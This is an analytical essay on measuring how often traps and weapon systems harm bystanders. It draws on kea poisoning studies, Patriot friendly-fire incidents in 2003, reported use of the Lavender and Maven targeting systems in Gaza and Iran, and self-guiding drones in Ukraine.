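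Kea died in 24 of the 222 cases (11%). The team found cereal bait in the digestive tracts of all 17 dead birds they could examine. The other seven had decomposed too far to examine, but the team counted them as poisoned as well. Because the team knew how many birds survived as well as how many died, they could calculate a death rate directly.

#### Birds that had learned to eat human food

Kea near busy roads, ski fields and villages steal or beg food from people. Kemp and colleagues compared 110 cases of birds living within 20 kilometres of such places with 112 of birds living more than 40 kilometres away. There were 21 deaths in the nearby group and three in the remote group, according to The Spinoff's *How many kea deaths by 1080 is too many?*. The death rates were 19% and 2.7%.

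Kemp and colleagues estimate that the odds of survival were 6.9 times as high for remote kea as for those near people, after allowing for whether helicopters had dropped poison at the site before. The 95% interval is wide, from 2.1 to 31.6. They explain the difference by saying that wild kea are naturally wary of new foods but lose this caution when they get rewards from rubbish bins and tourists. Lead poisoning, which is common among kea near people, may also affect their behaviour. The same pellet was therefore much more dangerous where the bystanders had learned to try new foods.

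Previous poisoning mattered even more. The odds of survival were 21.3 times as high at sites with a recent earlier drop as at sites with none, although the interval runs from 3.6 to 407. Kemp and colleagues think the earlier drop had killed the boldest birds and left the cautious ones. A low death rate in a repeat operation is therefore a poor guide to the death rate in a forest that has never had a drop.

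The researchers may have changed the birds' habits. Two of the three remote kea that died were young birds that had often visited a research hut built about 800 metres from where the team had caught them. The people in the hut avoided feeding them, but the birds may have stolen food. Without these two, the remote group would have had one death in 110 cases.

#### From a marked sample to a total

The overall death rate of 11% would be misleading for kea as a whole, because half of the cases came from areas near people, where only about 14% of the birds in a representative sample would live. Another 19% would live between 20 and 40 kilometres away, where the study had no birds. Weighting each group by its share of a representative sample lowers the death rate to about 5% if those intermediate birds behave like remote ones, or about 8% if they behave like the birds near people. Even these rates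 may be too high, because bold kea are probably easier to catch and tag.

Transmitters also fail. The Department of Conservation's *Keeping up with Kea* (2020) reports that in a later project in Fiordland, only six of 21 still worked when the poisoning operation began. Even if all six birds with working transmitters had survived, the true death rate could be as high as 39% by the zero-error formula.

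The same method could show how many deaths are missing from the M-44 records. Suppose that researchers put radio collars on foxes across a district and find that M-44s killed ten of them, but that the trappers' records include only four of the ten. The records would then be catching about 40% of fox deaths. If they listed 20 dead foxes in total, the real number would be about 50:

estimated deaths = recorded deaths / share of marked deaths that the operator recorded

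This works only if the trappers are equally likely to find and report foxes with and without collars. A trapper who knows that a biologist is tracking an animal may search harder for it, which would make the records look more complete than they are. The researchers should therefore keep the collared animals' locations to themselves until the trappers have filed their reports.

### Independent counts of civilian deaths

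Nobody can put radio tags on civilians before a battle, so independent investigators have to reconstruct the deaths afterwards. Groups such as Airwars and Iraq Body Count collect names, dates and places from local news, relatives, hospitals and social media, and Airwars compares them with what the armed forces have admitted. Investigators can also visit strike sites whether or not anyone has reported a death there, as the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal did at nearly 150 sites in northern Iraq in 2016 and 2017. They found that about one in five of the air strikes they attributed to the American-led coalition had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. Like the kea study, such surveys count the attacks that harmed no bystanders as well as those that did. They are weaker evidence in other ways, because witnesses may have fled, may not know whose aircraft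 dropped the bomb, or may hide that a dead relative was a fighter. Where two groups have compiled lists separately, statisticians can use the overlap to estimate how many deaths both missed, as with the two sets of cat cameras at Arid Recovery. The estimate will be too low if some deaths are hard for anyone to discover, such as those of a family with no surviving relatives to report them.

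## Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that the US Army fielded in 1984 and later adapted to intercept missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries fired at nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft. The victims were military aircrew, so the rule of distinction was not at issue. But the shootdown of one of the aircraft, a Tornado, resembled a Felixer's mistakes, because a computer matched a bystander to its description of a target.

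### How Patriot classifies a radar track

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station, where the crew watch symbols on a screen. The computer classifies each radar track as, for example, an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (which homes in on radar transmissions and so threatens the battery itself). According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British board of inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the computer recognises hostile missiles by their flight path and other characteristics, including a failure to answer a friend-or-foe signal.

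The crew can run the system in semi-automatic mode, where it fires only if an operator authorises it, or in automatic mode, where it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, criticises automatic mode as nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which operators can influence an engagement. Hawley is a US Army psychologist who has worked on Patriot for more than 35 years.

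The Army took the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where many more objects can be mistaken for a missile, so the design itself involved a context shift. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode, but began to rely on it during the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to direct each step of an interception.

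### The Tornado, the F-16 and the F/A-18

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. As it began its descent, its flight path met a Patriot system's computer criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the crew's screen showed one coming straight at them. The crew had about one minute to decide. They sent a friend-or-foe signal, got no reply and fired, killing the pilot and navigator. The British board of inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

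Later that month, a Patriot radar mistook an American F-16 for an enemy. The crew had left the system on automatic while they took cover, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The F-16's pilot mistook the battery for an Iraqi missile site and fired on it, but nobody was hurt. This incident does not count as a wrong attack by Patriot, because the battery did not fire. In a disarmed trial, testers would have counted it as one if the system had been about to fire.

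After the Tornado's loss, commanders ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. In the third incident, on 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back from Baghdad past Karbala when a Patriot system reported a ballistic missile heading for the area the system was defending. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired, and the missile killed one of the pilots, Lieutenant Nathan White. UPI (2003) reported that White's last email home had named Patriot missiles as a top concern.

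Experts disagree about what the computer had detected. CNA, a research organisation that analyses American military operations, says the computer misclassified White's jet as a ballistic missile (CNA 2018). Hawley says radar interference created a false track where there was no missile, and that the interceptor's own seeker then found the jet nearby.

If CNA is right, the shootdown belongs in the false-attack rate, because the system misjudged a real aircraft. If Hawley is right, the first error occurred without the system encountering anything, so testers would have to count false tracks per hour of operation, like the Felixer events that blowing debris set off in the Strzelecki Desert. They would also need to run other radars and transmitters nearby, since a battery tested alone might never suffer the interference.

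### Why silence did not mean an enemy

In identification friend or foe (IFF), a ground unit or aircraft sends a coded radio signal, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft replies automatically. Like a Bluetooth tag on a pet cat, IFF protects a friendly aircraft only if the equipment works.

The Tornado's ground crew had checked its encrypted IFF, known as Mode 4, before the engines started. A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the attack, but the British board found no firm evidence that the system answered any signal during the flight. The most likely cause was a power failure that did not trigger a cockpit warning, so the aircrew could not have known to follow the procedures for returning without IFF.

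All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but the Patriot battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The board counted this as a contributory factor. Loading them might not have saved this aircraft, because a power failure could have disabled both modes.

An IFF reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile. In a war with 41,000 friendly flights and nine enemy missiles, if 5% of the friendly flights failed to reply, 2,050 would be silent, or about 228 for every missile. The crew would need very good evidence from the flight path to conclude that a silent object was a missile.

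Patriot's flight-path criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were too loose. The Army had programmed the system to recognise the many kinds available worldwide, and the board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. All nine of the enemy missiles that Patriot engaged were ballistic missiles. Anti-radiation missiles usually come from aircraft, and Iraq's air force did not fly during the war. Iraq therefore probably fired none, in which case any attack on a supposed anti-radiation missile would have been a mistake. With tighter criteria, Patriot would have missed almost no real targets.

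### Crews who had learned to trust the computer

The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The British board found that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had trained mainly to recognise generic threats, and too little on threats specific to Iraq or on false alarms. If nearly every alarm in a drill is real, operators learn to assume that alarms are nearly always right.

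The Army's board criticised the training for "rote drills" that left little room for critical thinking, according to Hawley. It also recommended reprimanding the tactical director in the F/A-18 case for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley thinks this was unfair, because the crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had taught them. He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even with someone at the controls.

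The crews also lacked information that other units had. The battery that shot down the Tornado was still waiting for its communications equipment to arrive from the United States, and could reach its headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. In the F/A-18 case, an E-3 early-warning aircraft had tracked the jets and reported them as friendly, but the Patriot operators had not matched that report to their own track. CNA lists several earlier decisions that could have prevented the shootdown, including setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft.

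American and British officials emphasised different causes of the Tornado's loss. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command blamed the transponder and found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and without negligence. The British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause explained the loss. The British account is more useful to a tester because some transponders will always fail, whereas the Army could have changed the criteria, training and communications before the war.

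### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, compared the nine missile engagements with about 41,000 coalition flights over 30 days. It put the ratio of friends to enemies at 4,000 to one, but dividing its counts gives about 4,560 to one, a base rate of roughly 0.02% for enemies.

Patriot attacked friendly aircraft twice in 41,000 flights, a false-attack rate of one in 20,500 flights, or 0.005%. With only two events, the 95% range is wide, from about one in 170,000 to one in 5,700. Those two were among 11 Patriot attacks, so the wrong-target share was 18%. The M-44 cyanide ejector had a lower recorded share, 2.5% in 2011–2015, but that does not mean it was better than Patriot at telling targets from bystanders.

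The next table shows how many friendly aircraft Patriot would have attacked at other error rates, if it had still engaged the nine missiles.

| False-attack rate per flight | Expected wrong attacks | Wrong-target share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (the Felixer's limit) | 205 | 96% |
| 0.1% | 41 | 82% |
| 0.01% | 4.1 | 31% |
| 0.001% | 0.4 | 4% |

The error rate would have to be under about one in 87,000 flights to keep the expected wrong-target share below 5%. By the zero-error formula, testers would need about 260,000 independent flights without a mistake to demonstrate this with 95% confidence, more than six times as many as the coalition flew in the war.

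Missing a target was also dangerous. The coalition feared that Iraqi missiles might carry chemical warheads, and the Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. It counted eight interceptions as successes and the ninth as probable, while the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) claimed all nine. Switching the system off would therefore have been a poor answer. But better IFF and safe corridors could have protected most friendly flights without letting more missiles through.

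### Why flights are a rough denominator

One flight could involve several encounters, because an aircraft might pass several batteries, or the same battery twice, and each pass would be a separate chance for a mistake. The Defense Science Board points out that with 60 Patriot units and 41,000 flights, there were millions of possible observations. If every unit had observed every flight once, there would have been 2.46 million encounters, and the false-attack rate would have been less than one in a million.

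That figure is certainly too low, because the batteries were spread across eight countries and many flights never came near most of them. No public source gives the number of times a Patriot radar tracked a friendly aircraft. The computers could in principle have logged it, just as a Felixer logs the animals it does not spray.

Most of those encounters would also have been easy to classify. A jet flying level with a working transponder was at little risk, much like the cars that passed the Felixers at Arid Recovery. The aircraft in danger were those that descended towards a battery and did not answer IFF. If only 100 flights in the whole war had done this, one shootdown among them would be a rate of 1%, two hundred times the overall figure.

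Even the number of targets depends on how a target is defined. Patriot crews held fire on six other Iraqi missiles because of where the computer predicted they would land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. The hit rate was nine out of 15 if these six count as targets, but nine out of nine if the operator had declared only threatening missiles to be targets. The second definition fits the mission better.

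### The tests had already found part of the problem

Pre-war tests had revealed the weakness in IFF. According to a US Army briefing that Government Executive obtained in 2003, too few aircraft had been positively identified in past exercises in the region, and transponders had jammed when too many units queried them at once. Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, said that tests in the early 1990s had already shown communications problems in telling friend from foe. The Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed Mode 4 after such poor results in many exercises.

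Other parts of the testing were much less realistic. Testers had only one flight simulator for the newest version of Patriot, so they could test only one battery at a time. In Iraq, about 60 units shared the region with an average of more than 1,300 coalition flights a day. A simulator test of one battery could show whether the system intercepted a missile, but could not reproduce overloaded transponders, missing codes or very poor communication with headquarters.

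Patriot and the Felixer differ partly in what happens after a bad test result. A Felixer that fails its photo-only trial stays unarmed, but the Army had no comparable rule that kept Patriot out of automatic mode until its aircraft identification met a standard. More trials would have achieved little if commanders could ignore the results.

### Which wildlife methods might have exposed the fault

A disarmed run at each site would have been practical in Kuwait. British Tornados had flown from Ali Al Salem for years before the war, and flight records would have given testers a reliable way to check what the radar had tracked. Testers could have set up a Patriot radar under the approach to the base, kept the launchers off, and recorded every aircraft that the computer labelled as a missile.

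Tests with ordinary traffic might still not have revealed the problem, because a working transponder prevents the error. Suppose that a descent meets the missile criteria on one flight in 50 and that IFF fails independently on one flight in 100. The system would then misclassify only one flight in 5,000 as a missile, and a disarmed run of 200 flights would have about a 4% chance of revealing the error. If the pilots switched off their transponders on purpose, the chance would rise to 98%. The Felixer's testers similarly staged hard cases with chickens and pet dogs.

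For the same reason, testers should have reported results separately for level flight and descent, and for aircraft with and without a working transponder, because a single average hides differences in danger between these groups. They should also have reported false alarms separately for each category of missile. Commanders could then have seen that the anti-radiation category produced false alarms where there were few or no real anti-radiation missiles.

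Other wildlife practices would have missed important causes. The standby arrangement after the Tornado's loss was a kind of disarmed mode, and the F/A-18 was shot down when a Patriot launcher was returned to ready. The launcher fired because the computer had already selected a track to engage, whereas loading poison into a Felixer does not make it fire. Testers would have found this fault only by rehearsing the change from standby to ready with a false track on the screen.

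A disarmed run also can't fully measure how a crew behaves when they believe a missile is about to kill them. Testers could insert false tracks into realistic exercises and count how many the operators reject, much as they might test the person who reviews a starfish robot's proposals. But operators who know their launchers are off may take more time and question more alarms than they would in a war.

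### What changed afterwards

After the F/A-18 shootdown, the US Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Patriot did not fire again during the invasion. Hawley notes that approval often takes too long for ballistic missiles, so the rule largely took Patriot out of action. No more missiles came, so the restriction did the coalition no harm. Similar limits were still in force in 2017.

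The Army added satellite radio at battalion level and changed the software that classifies tracks and matches them with other units' reports. The Royal Air Force's commander recommended an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. These measures address the specific faults in the Tornado case well, because a pilot who knows the transponder has failed can follow the procedure for returning without one.

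The Army also added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught operators how to question the computer's classification. Hawley considers the training still too short. He reports that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests of later software, especially when events departed from the script. He gives no error rates, so we cannot tell how much the changes reduced the risk.

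*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy report from Americans for Responsible Innovation, treats the F/A-18 case as an example of a person approving a machine's decision. That overstates the person's role, since on Hawley's account the tactical director did not intend to approve a shot. The group wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks. This would not have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. The group says the crew had less than ten seconds, but the British board is the better source because it had access to witness statements from American personnel. The proposal also exempts time-critical defensive systems, which would probably include Patriot.

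Air defences have continued to shoot down friendly aircraft. In December 2024, the US Navy shot down one of its own fighters over the Red Sea. Navy investigators, whose findings were released a year later, blamed insufficient joint training, weak internal checks and poor cohesion between units. Abraham, in *Iran war*, reports that Kuwaiti air defences apparently shot down three American F-15Es on 2 March 2026 and that all six crew members survived. The article does not name the weapon, so these losses can't be attributed to Patriot.

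## Choosing people as targets: Lavender in Gaza and the strike on Minab

Patriot's computer classified aircraft by how they flew. During the war in Gaza, the Israeli army reportedly used software called Lavender to classify people, estimating from surveillance data how likely each resident was to belong to an armed group. Lavender recommended targets to human operators and did not fire, so it is not an autonomous weapon, but it sorted targets from non-targets, which is the task that field trials measure.

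Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets during the war. The Israeli military (IDF) disputes its central claims.

### How the software reportedly rated people

According to the officers, the army trained Lavender on data about known members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software then searched for the same characteristics in data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a similar machine without naming Lavender. The book's examples of suspicious signs include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

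Anyone rated above a threshold became a potential target, and the threshold varied. A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said that on days without enough targets, the army attacked people with lower ratings. At its peak the system marked 37,000 people. When officers defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the system began to mark police and civil defence workers. Lowering the threshold is like switching a Felixer to its more aggressive setting, except that nobody has published Lavender's error rates at each threshold.

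B. described spending about 20 seconds on each junior target, just long enough to check that the person was male. The armed wings have no women, so a female voice meant the software had probably made a mistake. This check could catch some errors, but it did not protect civilian men.

The IDF says that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, that the military does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict who is one, and that analysts must independently verify every target. The denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of Unit 8200's AI centre, who described a tool that ranked people by their likeness to known militants. But he also said, as the military does, that people made the final decisions. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, points out that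 outsiders cannot fully check the reported claims without access to the systems.

### The check on several hundred names

According to the officers, the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff had first manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom the software had marked. They concluded that it had correctly identified a person's affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases. +972 Magazine does not report the exact sample size, what evidence the staff used, or whether they could see the ratings.

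A random sample was a sensible way to start. If the sample contained 300 people, the 95% range for the share of mistakes would be about 7% to 14%, or roughly 2,600 to 5,100 of the 37,000. A larger sample would have narrowed that range but would not have fixed the other problems with the figure.

The 90% figure applies only to the threshold in use when the staff drew the sample. The people whom a lower threshold adds look less like known militants, so one would expect more mistakes among them. Suppose that Lavender had marked 20,000 people at the time of the sample, 10% of them wrongly, and that a lower threshold then added 17,000 people, 30% of them wrongly. The full list would contain 7,100 mistakes, or about 19%. The army would have needed a new sample each time it changed the threshold.

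The staff also checked affiliation, which is only part of identifying the right person to attack. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, a brother or somebody else, and the army then bombed that person at home. The name on the list could then be correct even though the man in the house was the wrong one. If the staff checked only the names, these mistakes are in addition to the 10%.

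An independent estimate of the size of the armed groups would provide a rough check on the list. If the groups had 30,000 members in total, at least 7,000 of the 37,000 marked people (about 19%) could not have been members, whatever the sample showed.

### From 3,700 people to a rate of 0.16%

The sample contained only people whom Lavender had marked, so the 10% is a wrong-target share, like the percentage of non-targets among the animals killed by M-44s. If it held for the whole list, 3,700 people were marked by mistake and 33,300 correctly. Converting this into a false-attack rate requires the number of non-targets whom the software screened:

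false-attack rate = (wrong-target share × people marked) / non-targets screened

If the software screened all 2.3 million residents once and the 33,300 were the only militants, the rate is 3,700 / 2,266,700, or about 0.16% per person. A few thousand unmarked militants would hardly change the result.

That is below the 0.5% limit that Australia sets for arming a cat trap. The table shows how the figure changes under other assumptions. The second row assumes that adult men make up a quarter of the population, or 575,000 people, and that the software screened only them.

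| Assumption | People wrongly marked | Wrong-target share | False-attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported figures, all residents screened | 3,700 | 10% | 0.16% |
| Reported figures, only adult men screened | 3,700 | 10% | 0.68% |
| Lower threshold, as in the example above | 7,100 | 19% | 0.31% |
| Felixer's limit, all residents screened, 33,300 marked correctly | 11,300 | 25% | 0.5% |

Counting only adult men more than quadruples the rate and puts it above the cat trap's limit, although the list of names is the same. Women and small children are mostly easy cases for software that looks for militants, much as passing cars were easy cases for the Felixer at Arid Recovery. Including more than a million of them makes the software look better at the difficult task of telling a fighter from his neighbour. The officers said that Lavender marked some minors, so the right group to count is probably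 somewhat larger than adult men.

As the last row shows, Lavender could have met the 0.5% limit while wrongly marking 11,300 people. The Felixer's rate is also measured differently, per photographed pass rather than per person. If Lavender updated its ratings as new data arrived, each update was another chance to mark the same civilian by mistake, so that person's risk over a whole war would be higher than from one screening.

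These figures count the people marked, and nobody has published how many of them the army attacked. If analysts checked every name as carefully as the IDF says, they would have removed many of the mistakes before any strike. If they usually checked only that the target was male, as the officers say, most of the wrongly marked men would have stayed on the list.

The 10% also does not measure the share of the dead who were civilians. The officers said the army preferred to bomb these men at home and for a time allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. One officer gave the example of a house containing one Hamas member and ten other people. If the bomb killed all of them, 91% of the dead would be civilians, even though Lavender had identified its target correctly. The IDF denies approving strikes by category and says it assesses the expected civilian harm for each target.

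### Why the label itself is in doubt

A clear photograph is enough to tell whether an animal is a cat, but whether a person is a lawful target depends on their role and conduct, and on when the attack takes place. The IDF says that members of an organised armed group are lawful targets, as is anyone directly participating in hostilities. Membership has no reliable outward sign, and a civilian who takes part in the fighting is a lawful target only while doing so.

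Lawyers also disagree about who counts as a member. The ICRC's 2009 guidance includes only people whose continuing role is to fight, not those who only recruit or raise money. The United States and some other governments use a broader test. One of the officers asked whether an unpaid helper, or someone who had left the organisation, should count as a Hamas operative. Two careful reviewers could read the same file and give different answers, so any measured error rate depends partly on the definition they use.

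The reviewers may also have used the same loose definition of "Hamas operative" that was used in training the software. A source who had worked with Lavender's data science team said that, under this definition, the training data included employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. Software trained this way will tend to mark other people who communicate like civil defence workers, and reviewers who used the same definition would have recorded a rescue worker as a correct result. If one in five of the people they accepted was a civilian of this kind, the true share of wrong targets would be 28%.

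If Lavender marked a man because of his phone contacts, and a reviewer confirmed it by looking at the same contacts, the confirmation would show little except that the reviewer and the system had classified the same data in the same way. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza, including Lavender, relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. A reviewer working from the same faulty data would miss many of the resulting errors.

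Better evidence sometimes emerges later, for example when interrogators question a detainee. In September 2025, +972 Magazine reported that, according to a classified army database, only one in four of the 6,000 people Israel had detained in Gaza were militants. That figure can't be applied to Lavender, because soldiers may have detained people for different reasons, but it does suggest that suspicion was a poor guide to who was a militant.

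An army could test its reviewers by asking them to assess 300 people the software had marked and 300 randomly chosen men it had not, without telling them which were which. Very few of the unmarked men should be militants, so if reviewers "confirmed" 60 of them, their standard of evidence would be far too low and their 90% agreement with the software would mean little. Two reviewers should judge each person independently, using some evidence that the software never had. Their report should list former members, civilian employees and mistaken identities separately, so that readers who define a target more narrowly can recalculate the result.

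### An outdated record in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that it killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* (Hindustan Times, 2026) gives a slightly different toll of 123. US officials have told several news organisations that American forces carried out the strike.

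The school building had once been part of a military base. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times (2026) show that a fence had separated it from the base by 2016. The nearby watchtowers were gone, the school had three public entrances and a painted sports field, and its walls were blue and pink. But the US Defense Intelligence Agency still coded the building as a military target when it passed the record to Central Command, the headquarters running the war.

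An American analyst had noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system with no connection to the main military intelligence database, according to CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese television summary of American press reports. Three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

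Lavender reportedly misclassified people based on their data. In Minab, according to these accounts, the forces attacked the building they intended to, and the mistake was already in the target record. A trial of the missile's guidance or image recognition could not have caught this mistake. Testers who scored the strike against the target list would have counted it as correct. The ICRC gives an example of the same problem, in which a bus returns to civilian use before the strike, though the record at Minab was about ten years out of date.

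The same thing could happen with a cat trap. If a land manager relied on an old survey showing no Tasmanian devils in a district and armed Felixers there, the devices might perform exactly as they had in trials and still kill devils. A fortnight in photo-only mode would probably reveal the mistake, because the devices would photograph devils walking past. A missile aimed at a fixed address has no equivalent stage that could reveal bystanders without harming them.

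The American military selected its targets with help from the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence and helps officers choose what to strike. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. But even perfect object recognition would not have corrected the school's label unless someone had also set up the software to compare old records with new images.

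Counting mistakes per target also gives little idea of the harm. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, including the school, where they killed 156 people. If the school was the only target chosen by mistake, under 0.1% of that day's targets were wrong.

### What Palantir and the Pentagon have said

CCTV reports that, according to American officials, some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that the company also says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Palantir may be right that Maven worked as designed. But if officers believed Maven was checking the age of the data, and nobody had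 set it up to do so, they had less reason to check the data themselves.

Maven reportedly included Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

Accounts of how much AI contributed have changed. An early Semafor report, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites sources who blamed people and calls the first speculation about AI wrong. By September, press reports said that Pentagon investigators had found over-reliance on AI alongside the faulty intelligence and old images. According to Shrivastav's summary in *Minab School Strike*, a Bloomberg investigation also blamed a rushed targeting process and deep cuts to the teams that work to protect civilians. These explanations are compatible, since trusting software too much is a human mistake.

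The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November 2026, according to O'Connor. In July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that the investigation had been with a military command for months, while leaders delayed ordering the usual review of the intelligence. Lawmakers had demanded the findings a few days earlier (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). The public account of the causes therefore still relies largely on anonymous officials, and some details may turn out to be wrong.

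### Testing the target list

An army can measure this kind of error by auditing its target list. Auditors would draw a random sample of records, find out from fresh images and other sources what each site is used for now, and count how many are no longer military. If a share e of the records is wrong, and the weapon picks the wrong object in a share r of its strikes, then

wrong-target share = 1 − (1 − e)(1 − r)

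provided that the two kinds of error are independent and never cancel out. With e at 2% and r at 0.1%, the result is about 2.1%. Making the weapon's recognition perfect would lower that only to 2%, so the army would gain much more from correcting its records.

Auditors should report the results by the age of the record. Suppose 1% of military sites pass into civilian use each year. A record that nobody has checked for ten years would have a 9.6% chance of being wrong, compared with less than 0.1% for one checked last month.

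If about 600 randomly chosen records contained no mistakes, the zero-error formula would give 95% confidence that fewer than 0.5% of the list was wrong. Even an error rate that low could leave many wrong targets in a large campaign. American and Israeli forces had struck 13,000 targets in Iran by the end of the first month, and 0.5% of those would be 65 sites. An audit can therefore estimate the list's overall accuracy, but staff would still need to recheck each site before a strike. At half an hour per site, rechecking 1,000 sites would take 500 hours, or about 63 analysts working one eight-hour day, which is a modest effort for an opening attack that planners can prepare in advance.

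It is easier to check whether a building is a valid target than whether a person is. The sports field and painted walls in Minab were visible from above, but no image shows whether a man has left Hamas. Even so, a school that looks ordinary from the air could have a command post in its basement.

Testers could also plant outdated records in a practice list, such as a barracks that is now a clinic, and file the evidence of the change in a separate database. They could then count how often the software or the staff flag these records. Before the war, such a test could have shown Central Command whether Maven did the checking that some of its officers expected.

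Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that merely copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors. Lewis cares less about whether a person or a machine decides than "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". Supporters of Maven say it has made targeting more accurate, but Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence for this. To settle the question, the Pentagon would have to count mistaken targets the same way before and after introducing the software, and publish both figures.

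## Self-guiding drones in Ukraine: what a field trial cannot reproduce

Unlike Lavender and Maven, which helped people decide what to attack, some of the software used in Ukraine runs on the weapon itself. Both armies attack vehicles, dugouts and individual soldiers with small explosive drones, which a pilot usually flies by watching video from the drone's camera. Jamming can cut the link between pilot and drone before the drone reaches its target, so engineers have fitted some drones with a small computer that steers them for the last part of the flight.

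### Following a target and choosing one

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of a self-guiding drone made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. An employee drove a car along a dirt road outside Kyiv. A pilot selected the car on a monitor, the software locked on to it, and the pilot let go of the controls. The drone, which carried no explosive, flew to the moving car by itself. In combat, its computer takes over for the last 500 metres.

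This test shows whether the drone can keep following a car, but not whether it can tell a military car from a civilian one, because the pilot had already made that decision. In a harder test, a second car would cross the path of the first, and testers would count how often the drone switched to it.

Most self-guiding drones in the war lock on to targets that an operator has chosen. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, both armies had until recently used machine vision on a large scale only for this purpose. The Institute for the Study of War describes Russia's Tyuvik drones, which went into serial production in 2025, similarly. A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard calls this "task-level autonomy" in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. These drones are not autonomous weapons as defined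 at the start, since a person selects the target.

It is not always clear whether a weapon is fully autonomous, and Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) note in *Meaningful Human Command* that there is no accepted benchmark for deciding. The Bumblebee, a drone from a venture of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, highlights soldiers, bunkers and vehicles before the pilot spots them, according to a sales pamphlet described by DroneXL (2026). The pilot still chooses the target, but perhaps mainly from what the software has highlighted, so testers would need to measure the errors of the pilot and the software together.

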